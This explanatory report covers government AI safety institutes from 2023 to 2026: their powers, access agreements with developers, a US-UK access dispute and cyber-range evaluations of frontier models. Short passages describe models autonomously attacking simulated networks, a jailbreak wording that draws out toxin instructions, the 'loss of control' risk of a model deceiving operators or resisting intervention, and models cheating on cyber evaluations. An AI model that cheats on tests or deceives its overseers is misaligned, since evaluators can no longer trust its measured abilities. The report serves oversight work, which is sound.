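# What government AI safety institutes delivered from 2023 to 2026

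## What are government AI safety institutes, and what powers do they have?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom launched the first one at a summit in November 2023, where the United States announced its own, and about a dozen governments now have similar bodies. They test models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sometimes before public release, and report their findings to ministers and the companies. The British and American bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names, but "AI safety institute" is still the general term for these bodies.

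"AI safety" is a loose term. Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the UK government takes it to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. Researchers still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Governments set up the institutes partly in response to that disagreement. The institutes can, for example, measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack.

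### From a taskforce to a network

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers announced in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release made AI a higher political priority. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, described the change in a letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the new institute on 26 October, and it opened on 2 November, during the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the US, Singapore and Google DeepMind had already agreed to work with it.

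Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over only the Taskforce's safety research and testing, while the parent department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and building up the country's AI capabilities. The team that looked for dangers therefore no longer had the job of promoting the technology.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made the case for such a body in its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Developers ran most of the tests on advanced models themselves, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, about weapons for example, that only governments hold. The department gave the institute three jobs: testing models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and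 the public. Early tests were to cover whether models could help criminals and other malicious users, whether they could harm society, for example through discrimination, how strong their protections were, and "loss of control", meaning a model that deceives its operators, copies itself or resists their intervention.

The US government announced its institute during the Bletchley summit and appointed its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2024, according to the reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. The government placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate anyone.

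Japan and Singapore already had institutes a week before the second summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* noted. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published around the same time, announced a partnership with a Canadian institute. It is therefore only roughly right to say, as some accounts do, that other countries joined after Seoul, though the summit did speed up the process. By November 2024 the AI Security Institute counted ten equivalents in a new International Network, which was due to hold its first meeting the following week. The AI Security Institute has also continued to make bilateral arrangements, including an agreement announced in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart.

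### What the new names changed

| Date | Body | Name | Stated mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | UK | AI Safety Institute | Prevent surprise from rapid advances in AI |
| November 2023 | US | US AI Safety Institute | Address AI risks from within NIST |
| 14 February 2025 | UK | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI |
| June 2025 | US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing, with the emphasis on secure innovation |
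| Autumn 2026 | US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Much the same duties, with "SI" in place of "AI" |

Britain's institute changed its stated mission before it was renamed. Its aim in 2023 was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". By its first anniversary, three months before it became the AI Security Institute, it described its purpose as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced systems. Its current wording, a scientific understanding of risks, is similar. Its list of topics has changed more. The 2023 testing agenda included bias and discrimination, which are missing from the research areas the institute now gives as examples, though it still studies how AI systems influence people and how society can withstand their spread.

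The word "security" in the institute's new name can mislead. In 2023 the department defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack or theft, but the institute also studies whether models behave as their makers intend, and whether people could keep control of a model that does not.

The American change of June 2025 went deeper. Carvao (2025) read the announcement by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as a move from safety to secure innovation, and found its language somewhat contradictory because the center would uphold national security standards without letting standards limit innovators. The center's latest name is mostly a change in vocabulary. President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026) on 29 September 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the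 order told every department to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and that some have yet to do so. The wording of the center's initial duties, as SSTI listed them in 2025, has barely changed.

### The vocabulary of testing

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when the British institute opened, but it stopped being one long ago. An institute that wants to understand the frontier therefore has to keep testing new models.

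*Pre-deployment testing* means testing a model before its developer releases it. A company planning a June launch might let an institute's staff test a near-final version in May. The timing matters because the developer can still change or delay the model. If it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies.

In a *capability evaluation*, testers measure what a model can do. The institute recently compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Testers can put hundreds of questions to a model automatically, have experts probe it in realistic scenarios, or run something close to a clinical trial, in which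 some volunteers attempt a harmful task with the model's help and others without it.

*Safeguards* are the training, filters and account rules meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. One example is a filter that blocks instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Capability and safeguards are separate questions, since a model may be able to help with something dangerous but reliably refuse. A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in March 2023.

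### Powers on paper

Under its founding paper, the British institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its evaluations have no pass mark and set no conditions for release. The paper also gave the institute no power to force companies to hand over models. Leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems, and the department would "seek" the same for the institute.

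This was public at the time. techUK (2024), a trade association, told its members that the tests were early warning signs and that developers would still decide what to release. The institute wrote in 2024 that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model as safe.

Three years later the legal position is the same. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute relies on companies' goodwill because it cannot compel them to share models, and that only legislation could change this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law, two of which are the lack of a power to obtain models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt their release.

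The American center also has no listed power to demand a model or delay a launch. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for national security risks, and help for industry to write voluntary standards. It tasks the center with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe bodies modeled on the British one in ten other countries, often built with British help. Apparently none of them can demand a model or delay a launch.

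The European Union's AI Office also has a mandate to evaluate frontier models, but unlike the British institute, which can only ask developers to cooperate, it enforces a law. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, of which the Office is a part, can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and require access to the model to evaluate it. The Commission can also order the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine providers, including those that refuse its requests, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

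In November 2024 the UK institute reported a government plan to put it on a statutory footing by defining its role in an act of Parliament. Parliament has passed no such act. The nearest thing now is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, proposed examining how the bill's regime could help to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The government tabled its amendment a week later, and descriptions of it differ considerably. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and to prevent repeats. Smith's opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes it as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies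 anywhere in the world and test their products.

Both could be right about the same clause, since ministers intend to fill in the detail later through secondary legislation. On the broad reading, the clause would create a power to compel testing, but ministers do not seem to want one. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that companies in the US and China build most of these models, so Britain might lose access to them if it were the only country with such a rule. That risk is real for a medium-sized market, but relying on goodwill has not guaranteed access either. In September the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from British testers, who regained access only after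 17 days.

### How testing was supposed to reduce risk

An institute that cannot issue orders can make people safer through its tests only if others act on the results. The founding paper called the tests an "early warning system" and said companies would be expected to act where governments identified risks. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes developers using the institute's findings to strengthen safeguards. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the aim was to find and fix vulnerabilities before the systems are widely used.

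Suppose testers find a way of wording questions that gets an unreleased model to explain how to make a toxin. They show the developer, which retrains its filter, and then they test the model again. Officials also learn that models can now give such instructions, and that a less careful company may soon release one without the filter. With this early warning, they can prepare hospitals, talk to allies or draft a law.

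The institute depends on the developer to provide the model and then to accept the finding, perhaps with a delay as a result. The committee of MPs warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public body and the company judge a model's safety differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had argued in May 2024 that the approach was failing to provide proper assurance. It wanted statutory powers, as well as tests of AI in the particular settings where people use it, run together with the regulators of those sectors. Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that cooperation has benefits that are hard to write into a law. The institute says its close work with companies gives it a privileged view of how they develop models, and a company under compulsion might hand over only the minimum. The strength of this defence depends on what the companies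 have shared and fixed.

Institutes are better able to find dangers than to confirm that a model is safe, and no legal power would change that. The department conceded in 2023 that tests might miss the full extent of a model's abilities and could not assure anyone that safeguards work. A successful attack proves that a safeguard has a flaw, but a failed one may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas.

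A warning also has to lead someone to act. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The concern had plainly reached the top of government, but six days after Burnham spoke, the business secretary ruled out mandatory testing.

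A fair judgement of these institutes has to separate output, outcome and capacity, which admirers and critics often confuse. *Output* is what an institute produces, such as a test result or a piece of software. *Outcome* is what changes as a result, such as a developer repairing a filter or a minister dropping a bad plan. Outcomes are much harder to establish, because the developer might have found the same fault unaided, so a claim of success needs some estimate of what would have happened without the institute. *Capacity* is the lasting ability to do the work again, which takes skilled staff, computers and continued access to new models. Capacity matters because a new generation of models arrives every few months, and even an excellent test result soon describes a model that few people still use. An institute might publish a great deal that nobody acts on, or prompt one important repair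 and then lose the people who found the fault.

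## How did the institutes get access to unreleased models, and how secure is it?

The British institute and the American center cannot demand unreleased models, so they have had to ask companies for them. Companies first agreed in speeches and summit statements, and later in signed memoranda. Since June 2026, the US government has also had increasing influence over who may see a new American model and in what order.

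### The promises of 2023

The earliest promise of access came in June 2023, before the institutes existed. Sunak told London Tech Week that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would offer British researchers early access to new models, according to Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. Five months later at Bletchley, he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). In the same speech, he welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had.

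The document behind the speech is much weaker. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists ten companies among the participants who recognised the importance of testing the next generation of models together with governments. None of the companies commits to handing over a model. The statement sets no deadline or procedure and does not specify which version the testers would receive.

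The statement divides the work between governments in a way that mattered three years later. Each government would arrange outside tests of the frontier models developed in its own country, and would plan to share the results, where that was safe, with the countries where people would use the model. Read strictly, this leaves the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to the US government and gives the UK only the results. But under the statement, every government also remained responsible for protecting its citizens from models deployed on its territory, and British officials could fairly use that to justify their own tests.

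By spring 2024 the promises appeared largely unmet. Only Google DeepMind had given the British institute a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to Politico reporting summarised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly found that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access Britain had asked for. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without leaving time for British tests. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules, and people at other companies worried about leaked trade secrets and delayed launches.

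It is less clear whether anyone had broken a promise. In the comments, readers of the newsletter questioned its account. One suspected that the commitment was only the Bletchley session statement, in which case the companies had violated nothing. Another thought that a spoken agreement probably existed, because the companies did not deny it when reporters asked, but accepted that they had broken no published written commitment. The second reading seems better, because Sunak described the companies' consent publicly in front of them and they did not contradict him. They could still disagree with him afterwards about what they had consented to.

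The Ada Lovelace Institute found that testers who got access to a model in this period could usually only send it prompts through an application programming interface (API), which let them see the model's answers but not the data behind it. The institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch" problem, in which a developer alters a model after the test. Even small changes may undo a model's safety features, so a good result for one version may be weak evidence about the version people end up using.

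### The written agreements

The US institute put its access in writing first, signing separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under each, it would receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and each company would also work together on research into measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

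In 2024 British and American testers were working as partners under a memorandum their governments had signed to develop tests together, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed national testing in a post quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. He welcomed OpenAI's agreement with the US institute, said it was important that pre-release testing happen "at the national level", and added that the US needed to keep leading.

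The UK government signed its own memoranda with three developers in 2025. All three are public, and most of their content is unrelated to testing. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) mainly covers using AI to improve public services and support the economy. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) also covers data centers and other infrastructure. Only the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) includes a promise of access to models.

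The American center then added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which it announced on 5 May 2026 in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that work with OpenAI and Anthropic was continuing under updated memoranda.

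| Date | Parties | Terms on access to models | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | US with OpenAI and with Anthropic | Major new models, before and after release | Not announced |
| February 2025 | UK with Anthropic | None; the two will continue joint research on capabilities and security risks | None given |
| July 2025 | UK with OpenAI | None; cooperation "may include" a new program for sharing technical information | None given |
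| December 2025 | UK with Google DeepMind | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | 36 months |
| May 2026 | US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Tests before and after release, in classified settings where needed | Not announced |

The May 2026 announcement gives the fullest public description of how access works. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies. By that date the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

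The stated purpose had also changed. In 2024, NIST wrote about safety risks and ways to reduce them. In 2026, the agreements were also meant to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". That goal gives the center reasons to test a model that have little to do with its safety.

### What the agreements leave out

None of the published terms specifies how many days testers get with a model, or whether they must receive the version the developer will release. Nothing obliges a company to wait for the results, fix a fault or allow the findings to be published. The center describes the improvements that follow its tests as voluntary. Each British memorandum ends with a statement that it is voluntary and not legally binding, so a company can stop cooperating without legally breaching it.

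Some of the written terms may not be public. The American agreements are known mainly from press releases. The British memoranda allow separate binding agreements, and the one with Anthropic mentions an existing partnership with the institute, which presumably has its own terms. Confidential contracts could well specify how long a test lasts and who may read the report, but Parliament and the public would have no way to check whether the parties comply.

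Ministers have said little about which companies provide early access. In January 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models the institute tests or can use, because of commercial and security sensitivities, but that the institute aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

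Companies have real secrets to protect before a launch, and an institute that revealed them would soon lose access to new models. There seems to be less reason to keep the mere fact of a test secret once the model is on sale. The government did not keep to the rule for long. In September 2026, when newspapers reported that the institute had lost access to one model, a spokesperson promptly named another that it had just tested. Because the government makes exceptions for good news, it is difficult for outsiders to judge how complete British access is.

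### The American government moves to the front

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to the most capable models. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The signed order cut the government's preview from the draft's 90 days to 30, which the lobbying firm BGR called a minor win for the technology industry in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

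Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides how well a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer that thinks its model may qualify can ask the government whether it does. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes a licensing or preclearance requirement.

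The 30-day period ends at the first release to selected partners, which may come long before any public launch. The threshold concerns only hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The order does not name the center. It gives the center's parent agency, NIST, a consulting role and gives an intelligence agency the power to define a covered model.

Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use the early access review to impose "soft mandates" on developers. Some evidence came on 12 June, when the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The company could not easily separate foreigners from Americans, so it cut off every customer, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think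 tank RUSI. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Altman reportedly told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", but that the company would work with the government. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

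Most details of the procedure are still not public. Officials met technology leaders on 4 August to settle it. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review would cover only closed models, not open-weight ones. More than a month after the meeting, the administration had still not released the finished framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers may be following rules that neither the public nor foreign governments can read.

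At the end of September, the heads of the largest American technology companies signed another voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agree to maintain internal controls so that their models behave as intended, and to have external auditors check that those controls work and that the models do not break into other systems. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of any penalty. Companies also appear free to choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. Trump said that a board would oversee the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would sit on it. As TechSpot describes it, the pact does nothing to secure government testers' access, and it could weaken their position if companies come to treat a private auditor as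 a sufficient outside check.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given it to the British institute before launch, although comparable American organizations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute. That cannot be right if the 2024 reports about Claude 3 were accurate. It was more likely the first such case since British testing became routine.

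Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, has acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic did not explain its decision, but British officials told the Financial Times they feared that American companies were turning protectionist in line with the administration.

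The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute continued to work closely with the company and had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release the previous week, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either. It began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after long talks.

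On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. At first, this account came from unnamed people: Politico's sources, a senior administration official who explained the policy to Politico, and a British official who confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

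Press reports leave it unclear which models the request kept from British testers. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted it as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but neither company had confirmed this. It is also unclear when the White House made the request and whether it explains the decision about Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, though Anthropic's mention of coordinating with the government suggests a connection.

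The Telegraph first reported the reversal on 11 October, saying that the administration had dropped its request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose account appears in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan became the first named source to confirm it. He said that Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its access and that he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reports both remarks.

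British testers had been without Mythos 5.1 since the start of September, so they may have waited longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports. Narayan's statement promised access but didn't name a model that the institute had received. There is no public evidence that the institute has tested a particular American model before release since then. The government refuses to comment on individual models, so the lack of public evidence is weak evidence either way. A system card crediting the institute with a pre-release test would be much stronger evidence of access than a minister's assurance.

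### The case for testing at home first

According to the unnamed official, the administration argues that these are American companies and that the US must secure its own systems before partners receive a new model. The argument has merit, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful to an attacker as soon as it leaves the company, and each additional organization that holds it is another place it could leak from. A government that tests a model first can also start repairing its networks sooner. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. British testers received GPT-6 Astra before its release, but American testers may have finished with it by then.

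The Bletchley statement also offers some support, because it gave the job of arranging tests to the government of the country where a model is developed. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, offered a more political explanation. He argued that Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a London-led network of institutes that depends on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed British regulation of online speech, which has little to do with testing models but may well affect how much goodwill Britain has in Washington.

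Britain replies that its citizens and hospitals are exposed to the same models. The Cabinet Office spokesperson said the risks "do not stop at national borders". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and wrote that the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, denying the institute access excludes some of the best testers available, which hurts Americans too.

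The American argument supports a short period of priority but is weak for anything longer. A 30-day head start, as in the June order, would give a government time to protect its systems and still let an ally test before the public launch, provided that the developer planned for both. The September request, as reported, had no public time limit. A company eager to launch might release its model as soon as the American review ended, leaving the British to test a product already in use. They might never get to test models like Mythos 5.1, which only selected partners may use.

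### Whose consent matters

Voluntary access has grown since the spring of 2024, when only one developer was reported to have shared a model with Britain's institute before release. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both shared some of their most capable models. Anthropic let the institute evaluate a preview of Mythos that April, including its ability to attack a simulated network. The US center completed its 40 evaluations without any power to demand a model. Critics who predicted that companies would never cooperate without a law were wrong, though a law might have produced more access, and sooner.

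The autumn dispute exposed another weakness in British access to American models, which needs the consent of both the company and Washington. OpenAI was willing to show Britain a model early in September, but the US government reportedly asked it to stop before the end of the month. The memoranda of 2025 cover only the company's consent. This includes the Google DeepMind memorandum, because although the laboratory is based in London, the signatory is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. A technology agreement between the two governments did not prevent the request, although it promises to advance the partnership between their testing bodies, including exchanges of staff, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*.

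Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law would deal with companies reluctant to give access, but it would do much less if the White House objected. If Washington again banned foreign access to a model, as it did in June, a developer with a British duty to provide it would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market, and most would probably choose to stay on good terms with Washington. The law would still have some value, because it would be harder for a developer to quietly comply if American officials merely asked it to withhold a model.

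The US center's access is more secure, although it too is formally voluntary. RUSI points out that companies that cooperate early can gain government contracts and trusted-partner status, and that the June directive was a reminder that what companies offer voluntarily "can also be commanded". A developer that refused American testers would run a risk that it doesn't run by refusing British ones. The center's position is weaker within its own government, where the NSA now defines which models matter most and could eventually test them too.

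McBride called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal makes that look too pessimistic for now, because a minister lobbied for access and apparently got it back within weeks. But he relied on diplomacy, and the next minister may have less to offer. Britain's only dated promise of access, from Google DeepMind, expires around December 2028, and the company is free to ignore it before then.

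## What did the institutes learn about what AI models can do?

The institutes' most detailed public results are about hacking. The British institute has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to replace its tests as models mastered them. It began by asking chatbots questions, then set *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text. Later it built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack.

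### A simulated attack from start to finish

In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on a range called The Last Ones. The range imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model starts inside the network, so the test cannot show whether it could break in from outside. The range's builders planted a 32-step route from a first survey of the network to full control, and they estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

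*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute runs tests of this kind. Nobody helps the model during a run. It can type commands and run Python programs, and it reads the result of each step before choosing the next. When the record of its work grows too long to handle at once, it replaces the older part with a summary. The software tells the model whether it has finished the whole task, but not how far along it is.

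Each run on The Last Ones can use up to 100 million *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. That many tokens cost about $85 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The score is the number of steps the model completes before its tokens run out, and a complete run means completing all 32.

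Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts at one cyber range and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates a site with industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems there, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial ones.

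The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had directed it to do so and given it access. The institute drew no stronger conclusion because the range, The Last Ones, has no defenders or security software to block the model, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but a model with a true rate of 15% or 50% could well produce the same result. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. It gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a share *p* of successes in *n* attempts, and with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

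(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, the interval is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The calculation assumes the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Later results on the same cyber range, from the Kimi K3 assessment and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, have equally wide intervals.

| Model | Reported | Complete runs of The Last Ones | 95% Wilson interval |
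|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

These numbers are too small to rank the models with much confidence. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished twice as often as the first, but if the two were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The newer version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement.

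The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of complete runs because it also counts partial progress. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps (22 to 16) is therefore more convincing than its lead in complete runs (three to none). But each step depends on the one before it, so a model that gets stuck at step nine never reaches the remaining 23. Ten runs of 32 steps therefore amount to ten observations rather than 320.

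The uncertainty matters less to someone planning a defence, because the risk is worrying at both ends of the interval. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once at the bottom of the interval and a 99% chance at the top. On a real network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders and make later attempts harder.

A success rate also depends on the computing budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expected it to do better with more. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger budgets raised scores in several fields and that newer models generally gained more from them. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate both what a model can do and how fast models are improving. Tests can also overstate ability when models cheat, and the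 institute reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

Anthropic's system card of 7 April had already reported a "striking leap" in the model's scores over Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). The British institute checked this independently, which was useful because Anthropic had an interest in the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that later compiled the public evidence on the model's hacking skills, noted that sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. The institute's test supported Anthropic's main claim, but also made clear that nobody had yet shown the model beating a well-defended network.

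GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks by finishing The Last Ones. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished it, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

### Two years of results from more than 30 models

AISI's broadest publication is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. Developers had published many results, but each tested its own models in its own way. AISI could run the same tasks on several companies' models over two years, usually ten times per task.

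The institute sorted its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, and by the third quarter of 2025 they completed half. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience. Models still did poorly on long attacks. On one simulated network with nine flags to find, they found the first increasingly often, but their success rates on the second and third remained low.

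That last finding went out of date fastest. The institute published the report in December 2025, and four months later Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack.

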